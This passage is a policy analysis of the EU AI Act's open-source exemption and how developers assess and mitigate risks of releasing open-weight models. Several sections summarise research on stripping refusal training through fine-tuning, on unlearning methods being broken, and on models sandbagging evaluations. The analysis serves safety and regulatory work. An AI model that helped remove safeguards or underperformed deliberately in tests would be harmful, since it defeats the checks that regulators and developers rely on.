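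The Commission also allows providers to verify users before they download a model, as long as the check does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. This is easier to reconcile with the usual definition, which mainly concerns what people may do with a copy once they have it. But verification is of limited use because the licence must let people redistribute the model, so the first person to pass the check can lawfully post the weights on a site without one. The developer may learn who downloaded the model first, but it cannot keep lasting control over who has the weights and still qualify for the exemption.

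### Making money from an open model

A provider that monetises its model also cannot use the exemption, and the Act's recital is stricter on this point than the guidelines. *Recital 103*, on the European Commission's website, excludes components that their developers monetise "through the provision of technical support or other services". Taken literally, this would rule out a company that gives its model away and sells support for it, a common way to earn money from open-source software.

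The European Commission's guidelines accept paid support, extensions and even premium versions if customers can do without them and the model itself remains free to use. A model does not qualify if people have to buy a service to access it or make it work. Dual licensing, where academics use the model for free and businesses pay, also rules out the exemption, as does offering the model only on the provider's own website for a fee or alongside advertising. Neither the recital nor the guidelines bind the Court of Justice, so a company that depends on selling support runs some risk that the court will prefer the recital's stricter wording.

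A company that publishes its weights and charges for a hosted version of the same model should therefore qualify, provided the free copy works without the hosting service. The exemption mainly helps companies like this, which have a business interest in the release but do not charge for the model itself. A developer with no commercial activity does not place a model on the market by uploading it, so it has no provider duties to be exempt from.

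Personal data can also count as payment. If a download page requires a name and email address, the provider may use them only to keep the model secure and may not profit from them. The recital also allows data use for compatibility and interoperability. A developer that verifies users for safety and then passes their addresses to its sales team would risk losing the exemption under either text. The only general exception is for transactions between microenterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets.

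### Information that must accompany the weights

The provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and usage. The Commission expects the usage information to cover at least the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. It should also explain what someone needs to build the model into an application, such as instructions, tools and hardware.

Releasing only the weights under an MIT licence would not qualify a model for the exemption. Much of the information that must be published with the weights is also what a provider would otherwise have to give to companies that build on the model, so the exemption saves less writing than it appears to. The larger saving is not having to prepare the technical file for the authorities, which includes the evaluation results.

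### The dispute over open-washing

Open-source organisations have generally welcomed the exemption. Osborne, writing for Linux Foundation Europe, says it recognises open source's contribution to research and economic growth. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face, tells developers that they may get "full or partial exemptions" for research models and freely licensed ones. Open Future complained in 2023 that Parliament's exemption did not cover foundation models. The final text does cover them, except those in the systemic-risk tier. It does less to meet Creative Commons's request that people who build on a model have enough information about it, because those people now rely mainly on whatever the developer publishes.

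Critics argue that the conditions are too easy to meet. They call it "open-washing" when a release benefits from open source's reputation without offering what people normally expect from an open-source release.

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, is much stricter than the Act's. According to Clubic's *Open source ou open weights*, it requires the training code and a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, but the developer does not have to publish the data. The Act requires only the training summary, which is compulsory for closed models too. inno3 calls the Act's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to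 reproduce the model.

The Commission's licence test addresses part of this criticism, because a company can no longer claim the exemption for a model it calls open if the licence restricts commercial use or large competitors. But a developer can still qualify if it releases weights under Apache 2.0 and keeps its training code and data private. Nobody has to certify the claim beforehand, so a developer that misjudges its licence may not find out until the AI Office asks for the missing documents.

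Few companies, though, are likely to open-wash their models to get this exemption. It spares a large company from preparing two sets of documents, most of which its engineers probably keep anyway, and from appointing a representative, which a company with a European office hardly needs. The publicity and customers that an open release attracts are surely worth more. Adopting the Open Source Initiative's standard would also leave very few models with the exemption, and some advocates of free software consider even that standard too weak because it does not require developers to release the training data itself.

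Another criticism is that models built for research can pass into commercial use unchecked. Suppose a university publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and a company builds it into a product. If the university released the model outside any commercial activity, it did not place the model on the market and does not need a copyright policy or training summary. The company may not need them either, unless it counts as the model's provider. This gap comes mainly from the rules on who is a provider, rather than from the open-source exemption. The product is still subject to the rules for AI systems, including those for high-risk uses.

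The licence test discourages caution. A developer who releases a model under a research-only licence, which would keep it out of commercial products, does not qualify for the exemption, but one who lets any company sell the model still can. This makes sense if the purpose is to encourage innovation, which is one of the two reasons the Commission gives for the exemption, along with transparency.

### Whether openness replaces documentation

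Recital 102 treats a freely licensed model as highly transparent if its weights, architecture and usage information are public. This is right for some purposes. Anyone with the files can see the model's size and structure and measure how it behaves on any test they choose. A company deciding whether a model is good enough to translate contracts may learn more from a week of its own tests than from the developer's documentation.

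The weights do not show which dangers the developer looked for, which tests the model failed or what the developer changed as a result. They also do not show the training compute, which helps determine whether the model falls in the systemic-risk tier and so loses the exemption. The AI Office would normally find the compute in the technical file, but exempt developers do not have to produce one. The Commission can still request the figure, but it has to know that there is a reason to ask.

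Under the AI Act, open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data because, as Recital 104 explains, an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the model was trained on. The same argument applies to the training process and evaluation results, yet the Act exempts open-source developers from documenting those. Recital 89 also encourages developers of smaller open-source components to publish model cards and data sheets, which would be unnecessary if an open release disclosed enough on its own.

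The exemption is easier to defend as help for small developers than as a fair exchange of one kind of transparency for another. Missing evaluation results do limited harm for a modest model, since others can test it themselves and choose a different one if they dislike the results. The public usage information also helps, although its quality on Hugging Face varies.

### What a developer loses at the systemic-risk line

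This reasoning fails for safety duties, because they require the developer to act rather than disclose information. Publishing the weights lets other people discover that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack, but by then attackers have the model too. Public scrutiny makes ordinary open-source software safer because maintainers can fix a fault and most users will install the new version. If a developer releases a safer version of an open-weight model, the people most interested in the dangerous ability are the least likely to switch to it.

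Open-source models with systemic risk lose the exemptions from documentation and from appointing a representative. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* includes a table that shows this for the two documentation duties. The authorities can hardly check a provider's risk assessment without knowing how it trained and tested the model. The documents cost little compared with the safety work that Article 55 adds. If a company already does such work, having its model classified as a systemic risk mostly means more formal procedures. A non-profit that had relied on volunteers and a good model card might have to hire a safety team.

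The line also removes the legal incentive to choose a free licence for the most capable models. Dropping a user limit or a ban on commercial use can help a developer qualify for the exemption if the model is below the line, but above it, Apache 2.0 and the Llama licence lead to the same duties.

A developer can also lose the exemption after release if further training takes the model past 10^25 FLOP or the Commission designates it as carrying systemic risk. The developer would then have to document training runs and tests that may have happened a year or more earlier. Anyone publishing a model near the compute threshold would benefit from keeping those records from the start, even while the exemption applies.

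## Assessing the risks of a model that anyone can alter

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A company that hosts its model can test the version people will use, but an open-weight developer has to assess a model that other people will change.

### What the developer must do before release

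The Code of Practice sets out the steps of the assessment in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory that completes every step may still have to defend its conclusions.

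The first deadline is for the Safety and Security Framework, which a signatory must finish within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. Notification is often due before the main training run, so developers may be deciding which risks to accept months before they have anything to test. The Framework must define measurable levels of dangerous capability, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers, and describe the safeguards the company would need at each one. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do. For cyberattacks, a tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without expert help.

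In the assessment itself, the developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Four risks are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of human control over the model

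For each risk, the developer has to write scenarios of how harm could occur, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be as simple as "moderate" or as precise as a range of damage in euros.

The tests must be accurate and reproducible, and their results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the laboratory. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most of them and says testers should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Some of the testing must be open-ended, since a fixed set of questions cannot reveal an ability that nobody thought to look for. Independent evaluators must normally take part too.

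The developer may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. By the time of release, it must give the AI Office a Model Report containing its reasons for that decision, the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. This is a bigger concession for open weights than for a hosted model, since thousands of people may have downloaded the files before the AI Office sees the complete results.

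### How open release enters the assessment

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act includes "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. The Code also lists both as sources of risk, and includes irreversibility among the features that contribute to a risk being systemic. An open-weight developer therefore has to take the form of release into account, although neither text sets a stricter limit for open models.

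Open release worsens some risks more than others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, finds no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely. Its main concern is misuse, which the developer can no longer see or stop after release.

When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin in case people bypass or disable its safeguards. For a hosted model, the margin might cover the small share of harmful requests that slip past a filter. An open-weight developer can count only safeguards that are trained into the weights and still work after others alter the model. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning,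 and the developer must consider its release strategy when judging their robustness.

The more a developer's decision to release a model depends on its safeguards, the more thoroughly the developer has to test them. An open-weight developer can therefore justify a release in two ways. It can show that the safeguards survive determined attempts to remove them, or that the model would be acceptable without any safeguards, in which case their strength matters much less.

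The Code's definition of a model supports this approach because, for risk assessment, "model" generally covers every version that contributes to the systemic risk, including those with few or no safeguards. The Model Report must also compare the risk with safeguards to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The difference shows how much the safeguards achieve for a hosted model, but the risk of releasing an open-weight model is much closer to the second figure.

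### Why testing the released version is not enough

A model can score badly on a test of dangerous abilities because it lacks them or because it refuses to use them. If it refuses every question about making a pathogen, it scores zero even if it could have answered them all correctly. These refusals are an obstacle for users of a hosted model, but someone who can retrain the model may be able to remove them. Retraining the model or connecting it to better tools can also improve its performance on a particular task.

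The problem can be put in simple mathematical terms. Let s(v) be the score of version v on a test of some dangerous ability, and let V be the set of all versions that an attacker with a certain budget could make from the published weights. The developer needs to know the highest score among them:

W = max s(v), for all v in V

The released version belongs to V, because an attacker can leave it unchanged. W is therefore at least as high as the released version's score, and may be much higher. Testing only the released version gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

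Tse and colleagues recommend that developers simulate tampering to get closer to an upper bound. But a simulation gives another lower bound, because it shows only what one team managed to get out of the model. It is a good estimate of W if the team had at least as much skill, money and time as the attackers would have. The estimate can also go out of date, because V grows as people invent better training methods and tools, even though the published weights stay the same.

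The Code addresses this through its rules on elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities during testing. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the developer's risk scenarios. They may need to fine-tune the model or give it tools or more computing time. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms in tests, which is known as sandbagging.

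Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. If a scenario involves an amateur misusing a downloaded model, the developer should therefore consider who might have altered the model before the amateur found it.

Developers test their models in different ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with the Code's requirements, including the makers of the open-weight models Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6. The reported methods include setting flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests, and counting a weapons-related test as a success if any of five attempts works. These methods bring the score closer to what a patient attacker would achieve, but they are not enough for an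 open release because they do not involve altering the weights.

### What worst-case tests have found

OpenAI ran one of the best-known worst-case tests before it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. These were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers acted as a well-equipped attacker and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared the altered versions with closed models and other companies' open-weight models on tests of dangerous capability.

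The altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability in both subjects under its own safety framework. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing, unaltered open model came close to the altered gpt-oss. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release the models.

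The study is close to what the Code requires, since OpenAI has more expertise in training models than almost any attacker. But OpenAI chose and ran the tests on its own model and set the level that counted as "High". The worst-case training also covered only two of the Code's four compulsory risks.

OpenAI probably had no duty under Article 55 to do any of this. It reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed the Commission gives for the H100, this comes to at most about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, because chips never run at full speed throughout training. The model was therefore below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, unless OpenAI left out a large amount of computation that the Commission would count, such as generating training data.

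Other research suggests that an open-weight developer should not rely much on a model's refusals. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a few dozen training examples could remove a model's safeguards within minutes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites this finding as evidence that current protections against tampering are insufficient. Studies that Tse and colleagues review suggest that filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection.

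Gomes also points out that hosted models can have the same weakness. He cites a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, who compromised the safety training of Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one. They did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. Restricting open weights would not have prevented the attack on the closed model. But a company that offers fine-tuning can at least inspect the customer's training data and test the altered model.

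### The marginal-risk argument

Even if an altered model can help an attacker, the attacker may already have something just as good. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and proposed a six-step analysis. The table applies it to an invented example, in which a developer wants to publish a model that is good at finding software flaws. The developer has a test of 100 tasks that represent parts of a cyberattack.

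| Step | Application to the example |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Criminals with modest skills break into the networks of small companies |
| Establish the existing risk | They complete 20 tasks with search engines and ordinary hacking tools, or 46 with an altered version of the best open-weight model already available |
| Consider existing defences | Companies install security updates and monitor their networks |
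| Measure the marginal risk | With an altered version of the new model, the criminals complete 50 tasks, 4 more than before |
| Consider how easily people can defend against the added risk | Companies and software makers can use the new model to find and repair the same flaws |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | The tasks may be easier than attacks on real networks, and better methods of alteration may appear |

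The new model adds 30 tasks compared with a search engine, but only 4 compared with the best existing open model. Someone who looks only at the first comparison might conclude that the release is dangerous, while one who looks at the second might see little reason to prevent it.

The added risk depends on what the 4 extra tasks are, as well as how many there are. If criminals normally fail because they cannot get from one infected computer to the rest of the network, a model that solves this problem could make many more attacks succeed. If the extra tasks involve writing slightly better phishing emails, the effect may be negligible. The developer still has to estimate how much real harm the difference would cause.

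The measured risk also depends on the choice of baseline. In the example, a hosted model might help criminals complete 60 tasks if its provider did not notice them and close their accounts. With that model as the baseline, the new release appears to add nothing. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models were between 5 and 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Counting hosted models in full would therefore make almost every open release appear to add no risk, while ignoring them could make the first open model to reach a new level of ability appear to add a lot. The most sensible baseline includes hosted models only to the extent that criminals can misuse them.

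The comparison should also include the cost of using a model. A small model that matches the abilities of a much larger one may not advance the frontier, but many more people can run it. The smaller gpt-oss model, for example, needs only about 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good home computer. Gomes argues that the Qwen3.5 models, released in February 2026 with versions for local use, weaken the assumption that only organisations with powerful hardware can make meaningful use of open weights.

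The method does not always favour open release. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it in 2024, they considered the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically but considerable for creating intimate images of people without their consent. They also found that most earlier studies of misuse had not collected enough evidence to establish the marginal risk.

### Objections to marginal risk

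According to Tse and colleagues, most current evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with a baseline of existing tools and other models. A fair comparison takes a lot of work, because the developer has to alter its competitors' models as carefully as its own. Without a fair comparison, a developer can claim that "similar models already exist" and choose whichever comparison makes its release look safest.

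This is a reason to collect better evidence rather than to abandon the idea. Companies could share the cost, and the Code encourages them to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. It also lists market analysis of other models' abilities as a way to gather information for a risk assessment. But developers can hardly rely on a baseline to justify a release until they have measured it properly.

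Small increases can also add up. Tse and colleagues take this warning from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the research on AI risks. If five models in a row each add 4 to the number of tasks that criminals can complete in the example, the total rises from 46 to 66. Yet each developer could truthfully report that its own model made little difference.

Developers could prevent this by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model available on a certain date. The Code's risk tiers have a similar effect, because the developer must define them by the model's capabilities. If a tier begins at 60 completed tasks, a model that completes 62 falls within it, even if the previous model completed 58.

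The hardest objection to answer is that each open release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a developer decides not to publish a model that would allow criminals to complete 60 tasks, because the best open model allows only 46. A competitor then publishes a model that allows 58. The first developer's model has not changed, but its marginal risk has fallen from 14 tasks to 2. The least cautious company can therefore decide what all the others may reasonably publish.

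This is a realistic concern because companies follow such different standards. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can, after hardly any evaluation, freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They cite Meta, which released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework.

The Code's cybersecurity rules have a similar effect. Signatories normally have to protect a model against theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief could download the better model instead. But it also means that one company's open release of a powerful model can end this commitment for every weaker model, including those of other companies.

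Defenders of the marginal-risk approach reply that the baseline has changed. If criminals can already download an equivalent model, withholding a second one protects hardly anyone, while researchers and businesses lose a useful tool. Gomes goes further and argues that restrictions may push people towards unsupervised alternatives or providers outside Western regulation. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. He also describes a network that smuggled restricted Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million.

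These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that withholding a particular model leads to more misuse. An employee who uses a forbidden chatbot to save time is very different from someone looking for help with a biological weapon. The simpler reply, that an equivalent model is already available, is more convincing when it is true. However, it justifies only later releases, not the release of the first such model.

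### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code has its own, more limited form of comparison. If a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model on a particular risk, the developer does not need independent evaluators to test it for that risk before release. It also does not have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the comparison holds for every risk, the developer can stop updating its Model Report every six months and does not have to publish summaries of it.

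The developer must first identify the new model's risks and find no materially different way it could cause harm. The model must then score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

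The reference model must either have been through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025. Mistral, which according to Özcan and colleagues has reportedly committed to the Code, might therefore use Mistral Large 2, released a year before the Code, as a reference if it has no reasonable grounds for thinking that model's risks are unacceptable. But a new flagship model would almost certainly score higher than one from 2024 and fail the comparison.

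A competitor's open-weight model is less certain to qualify as a reference model, because the developer needs "sufficient visibility" into its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a developer has this visibility into its own models and into any other model for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Downloading a competitor's model provides the weights, but not the training records or internal test results.

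The comparison also works poorly when a company wants to publish a model it already hosts. The hosted and downloadable versions may have identical abilities, but the downloadable one loses the filters and account checks. The Code compares individual versions of models for this purpose, so the company could not treat the two as the same. It would have to show that losing those safeguards does not materially increase the risk.

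The rule on minor increases could let risk rise gradually, as assessing only marginal risk could. A developer could compare each new model with the previous one and disregard a small improvement each time. The Code does not clearly prevent this, because a model that has completed its own assessment can become the reference for the next one. A cautious developer would also compare each new model with the last one that independent evaluators tested.

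### Whether the Act allows a marginal-risk defence

Under *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities, and a model that matches the most advanced ones has them. A developer therefore cannot avoid the tier by showing that its model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what is already available, is close to zero.

The definition of systemic risk leaves slightly more room for the argument. It covers only risks that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. If much weaker models already write equally convincing phishing emails, the developer can argue that the phishing risk is not specific to advanced models and so is not systemic. Pointing to an equally advanced competitor on Hugging Face does not help the developer, because both models have the same high-impact capabilities.

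The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission to emphasise this part of the definition. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text, they say they expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years, and ask the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. On that reading, the provider of an open-weight model well behind the leading ones would have much less to assess.

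Marginal risk is most useful when the developer estimates how serious a risk is. The Code describes the weapons and cyberattack risks that developers must assess partly in terms of "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. To judge whether its model lowers a barrier, a developer must consider how high the barrier already is. Good evidence that criminals already have an equivalent model would therefore support a lower estimate.

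The developer must still explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. It writes its own acceptance criteria, so it could include a comparison with models that are already public, but it has to justify those criteria to the AI Office. Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", so the AI Office could reasonably reply that a serious danger is not acceptable just because several companies each contributed a small part of it. A developer has a stronger case if worst-case tests show that even an altered version of its model stays below the dangerous tier, as OpenAI claimed for gpt-oss, because that result does not depend on what competitors have published.

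## Choosing safeguards and a form of release

After assessing a model's risks, a developer must reduce the ones it finds unacceptable and decide whether and how to release the model. Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice* (2025) gives examples of safeguards, and other parts of the Code add monitoring, usage restrictions, recall and protection against theft. An open-weight developer most needs to know which of these measures still work on a copy that someone else controls, but the Code does not sort them that way.

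### Which safeguards outlast publication

| Measure named in the Code | Does it travel with the weights? | Effect once anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | No | Works only where a host chooses to do it |
| Limiting access to vetted users, then widening it | No | Ends when the weights are public |
| Logging and analysing use | No | The developer sees only its own hosted service and public sources |
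| Withdrawing or recalling the model | No | Stops official downloads but leaves existing copies in use |
| Protecting the weights from theft | No | The commitment ends at publication |
| Licence terms and usage restrictions | Only as text | Restrain people who respect them or fear a lawsuit |
| Safety tools for other companies | They can accompany the weights | Help those who choose to use them |
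| Identifying AI agents and monitoring their incidents | Partly | Users can remove identifiers, and other companies must cooperate |
| Training the model to refuse requests | Yes | Others can train the refusals away |
| Quantitative safety guarantees | Yes | Cover only the version that the developer analysed |
| Making the model's reasoning easier to inspect | Yes | Helps people who want to check the model |
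| Filtering the training data | Yes | The model lacks the knowledge until someone supplies it |

A company that hosts its model can use all of these measures, but once it publishes the weights, it relies mainly on refusal training and filtered data.

Safeguards that are easy to remove still have some value. Tse and colleagues give the example of a guard model, a second model that screens prompts and answers. Anyone with the weights can bypass it, but it prevents some accidental misuse and gives companies that build on the model a starting point for their own safety systems. But it does little against determined attackers, who matter most in a systemic-risk assessment.

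Some monitoring also continues after publication. The *Code of Practice* lists methods such as watching software repositories, known malware and public forums, and offering anonymous reporting channels. A developer that also hosts the model must monitor the hosted version. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable hosted models as a clue to what people do with downloaded copies. The clue is imperfect because a criminal who knows that the hosted service keeps records has good reason to download the weights instead.

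### Protecting weights that will later be public

Under Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice*, signatories protect a systemic-risk model until anyone can download its weights or the developer has securely deleted them. In a staged release, the protection has to last until the final stage. Protection matters even if the developer plans to publish the weights, because it may still decide against publication during testing, and a theft would take away that choice. The thief might also post an early version that has no refusal training.

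Each signatory sets a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, which must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The Code describes such an outside group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. They have their own infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company.

The expected defences include encryption, background checks on staff, frequent penetration testing and a register of every device that stores the weights. A company may replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same objective. A research consortium with working copies at several universities would find the register and the background checks particularly hard to manage.

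Companies also have to check their training data for tampering. This matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because a hidden flaw can spread into everything others build on the model, and the developer cannot repair copies people have already downloaded.

The developer may still have weights to protect after the release. Suppose it publishes a model that refuses dangerous requests and keeps an internal version that answers them. The most natural reading of Commitment 6 is that the internal version still needs protection, because its weights are not public. The exemption for models less capable than one already available for download would not clearly apply, since the two versions have much the same abilities.

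### Filtering the training data

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising safeguard for open-weight models. Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats from the data. To find this text, they flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a classifier, a small model trained to sort text, to select which to remove. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats.

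The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. This was over ten times better than existing safeguards that developers add after the main training run. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

A serious attacker could afford much more than this. Fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the formula for training compute, or roughly seven hours on one H100 chip at 50% utilisation. Finding suitable text would probably be harder than paying for the chip.

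The models were also small. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, using around 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the systemic-risk threshold. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, so the result does not show how well filtering would protect a model in the systemic-risk tier.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Tse and colleagues add that researchers do not yet know which training content produces which abilities. A developer may therefore remove too little, or remove harmless material that the model needed.

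Filtering training data probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. Breaking into a network draws heavily on ordinary programming knowledge, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the model for most customers. Whatever the subject, the developer has to filter before the main training run. If an assessment showed that the finished model contained too much information about pathogens, the developer would have to retrain it from the beginning.

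### Tamper-resistant training in 2026

Researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove from models that have already learned something dangerous. Özcan and colleagues describe one method, Tampering Attack Resistance, as promising but at an early stage. It simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. Ideally, removing the safeguard would cost nearly as much as training a new model.

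Researchers had not reached that goal by 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited by Tse and colleagues, describes such methods as promising but so far difficult to make robust. "Unlearning" is supposed to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, but attackers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples. This suggests that the methods hid the knowledge instead of erasing it. Even if the erasure were complete, a user could supply the information in the prompt.

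Tests can also make these defences look more durable than they are, because a method may resist every attack its inventors tried and still fail against a slightly different one. Signatories of the Code have to describe the limitations of each safeguard in the Model Report, so a developer that relies on tamper resistance should report which attacks it tried and how much they cost.

Two other approaches would leave less for an attacker to recover. Developers could train a model with its dangerous abilities in separate modules and release it without those modules, but researchers have shown this only at small scale. Developers could also encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with an authorised key. Nobody has demonstrated this for a frontier model, and the model would hardly be open if users needed the developer's permission to run it.

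### From full release to no release

If the safeguards cannot make an open release acceptable, the developer can choose a more limited release. A full release gives everyone the weights at once. It offers the greatest benefit to researchers and companies, but the developer has to be confident about every version others might make.

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model to a small group or through a hosted service, and publishes the weights later. Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice* lists "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as a possible safeguard. The early stages give the developer time to find faults while it can still correct them, though they reveal less about what people will do once they can retrain the model. These stages help only if the developer is willing to cancel the last one.

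With vetted access, only approved people receive the weights. Özcan and colleagues compare this to dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive medical data under security rules. However, a single leak makes the weights public. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them on a public forum about a week later. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model without receiving the raw weights. A sandbox lowers the risk of a leak but restricts what the researchers can do.

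A developer can also keep the model on its own servers. It can then use every safeguard in the table, but customers have to send the developer their data and accept that it may change or withdraw the model. A developer that starts with this option can still choose one of the others later, but it cannot take back weights it has already released.

The last option is not to release the model. Measure 4.2 also requires that risks be acceptable for developing and using a model, so a bad enough assessment could stop the company from using it internally. The company would have to keep protecting the weights until it deleted them, unless a more capable model became available for download.

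### Three risk zones and a lower threshold

Tse and colleagues propose choosing among these options by sorting models into three zones. Three of the eight listed contributors are from Z.AI, which develops the open-weight GLM models and so has a commercial interest in the framework. The other five are from Concordia AI.

A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and the versions that others may make from it, including deliberately harmful ones. The developer can then publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer chooses a staged release, vetted access or a hosted service while it considers whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, others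 have to strengthen their defences instead.

The framework sets lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The invented cyberattack test from the discussion of marginal risk shows why. Suppose a model becomes unacceptable if criminals can use it to complete 60 of the 100 tasks, and a new model without safeguards would let them complete 70. On the developer's servers, filters and account closures might hold them to 40, so the developer could offer the model there. If the developer published the weights, the criminals could complete 70. To be safe to publish, the model itself would have to stay below 60, with some margin for later improvements.

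Tse and colleagues consider four factors when setting a threshold: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can withstand the harm. A threshold can rise if society becomes better able to withstand the harm. If companies that make synthetic DNA screened every order, for example, a model with some knowledge of pathogens might become safe enough to publish.

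The framework recommends judging the four factors together instead of testing each one separately. This lets developers consider circumstances that a fixed threshold would miss, but two developers could put the same model in different zones. A company that wants to publish a model can also overrate society's resilience, which is much harder to measure than benchmark performance.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

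Tse and colleagues use Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. According to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the company launched the model on 14 August 2026 through its coding products and API. The company said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after further safety evaluation and "hardening" (strengthening the model's safeguards).

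Z.AI had reason to be careful, because it said that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities improved faster than it had expected when it kept GLM-5.2's base model and expanded the later stages of training. The score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks within a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. If these figures from Z.AI are right, they also show a limitation of data filtering, because the gain came after the main training run.

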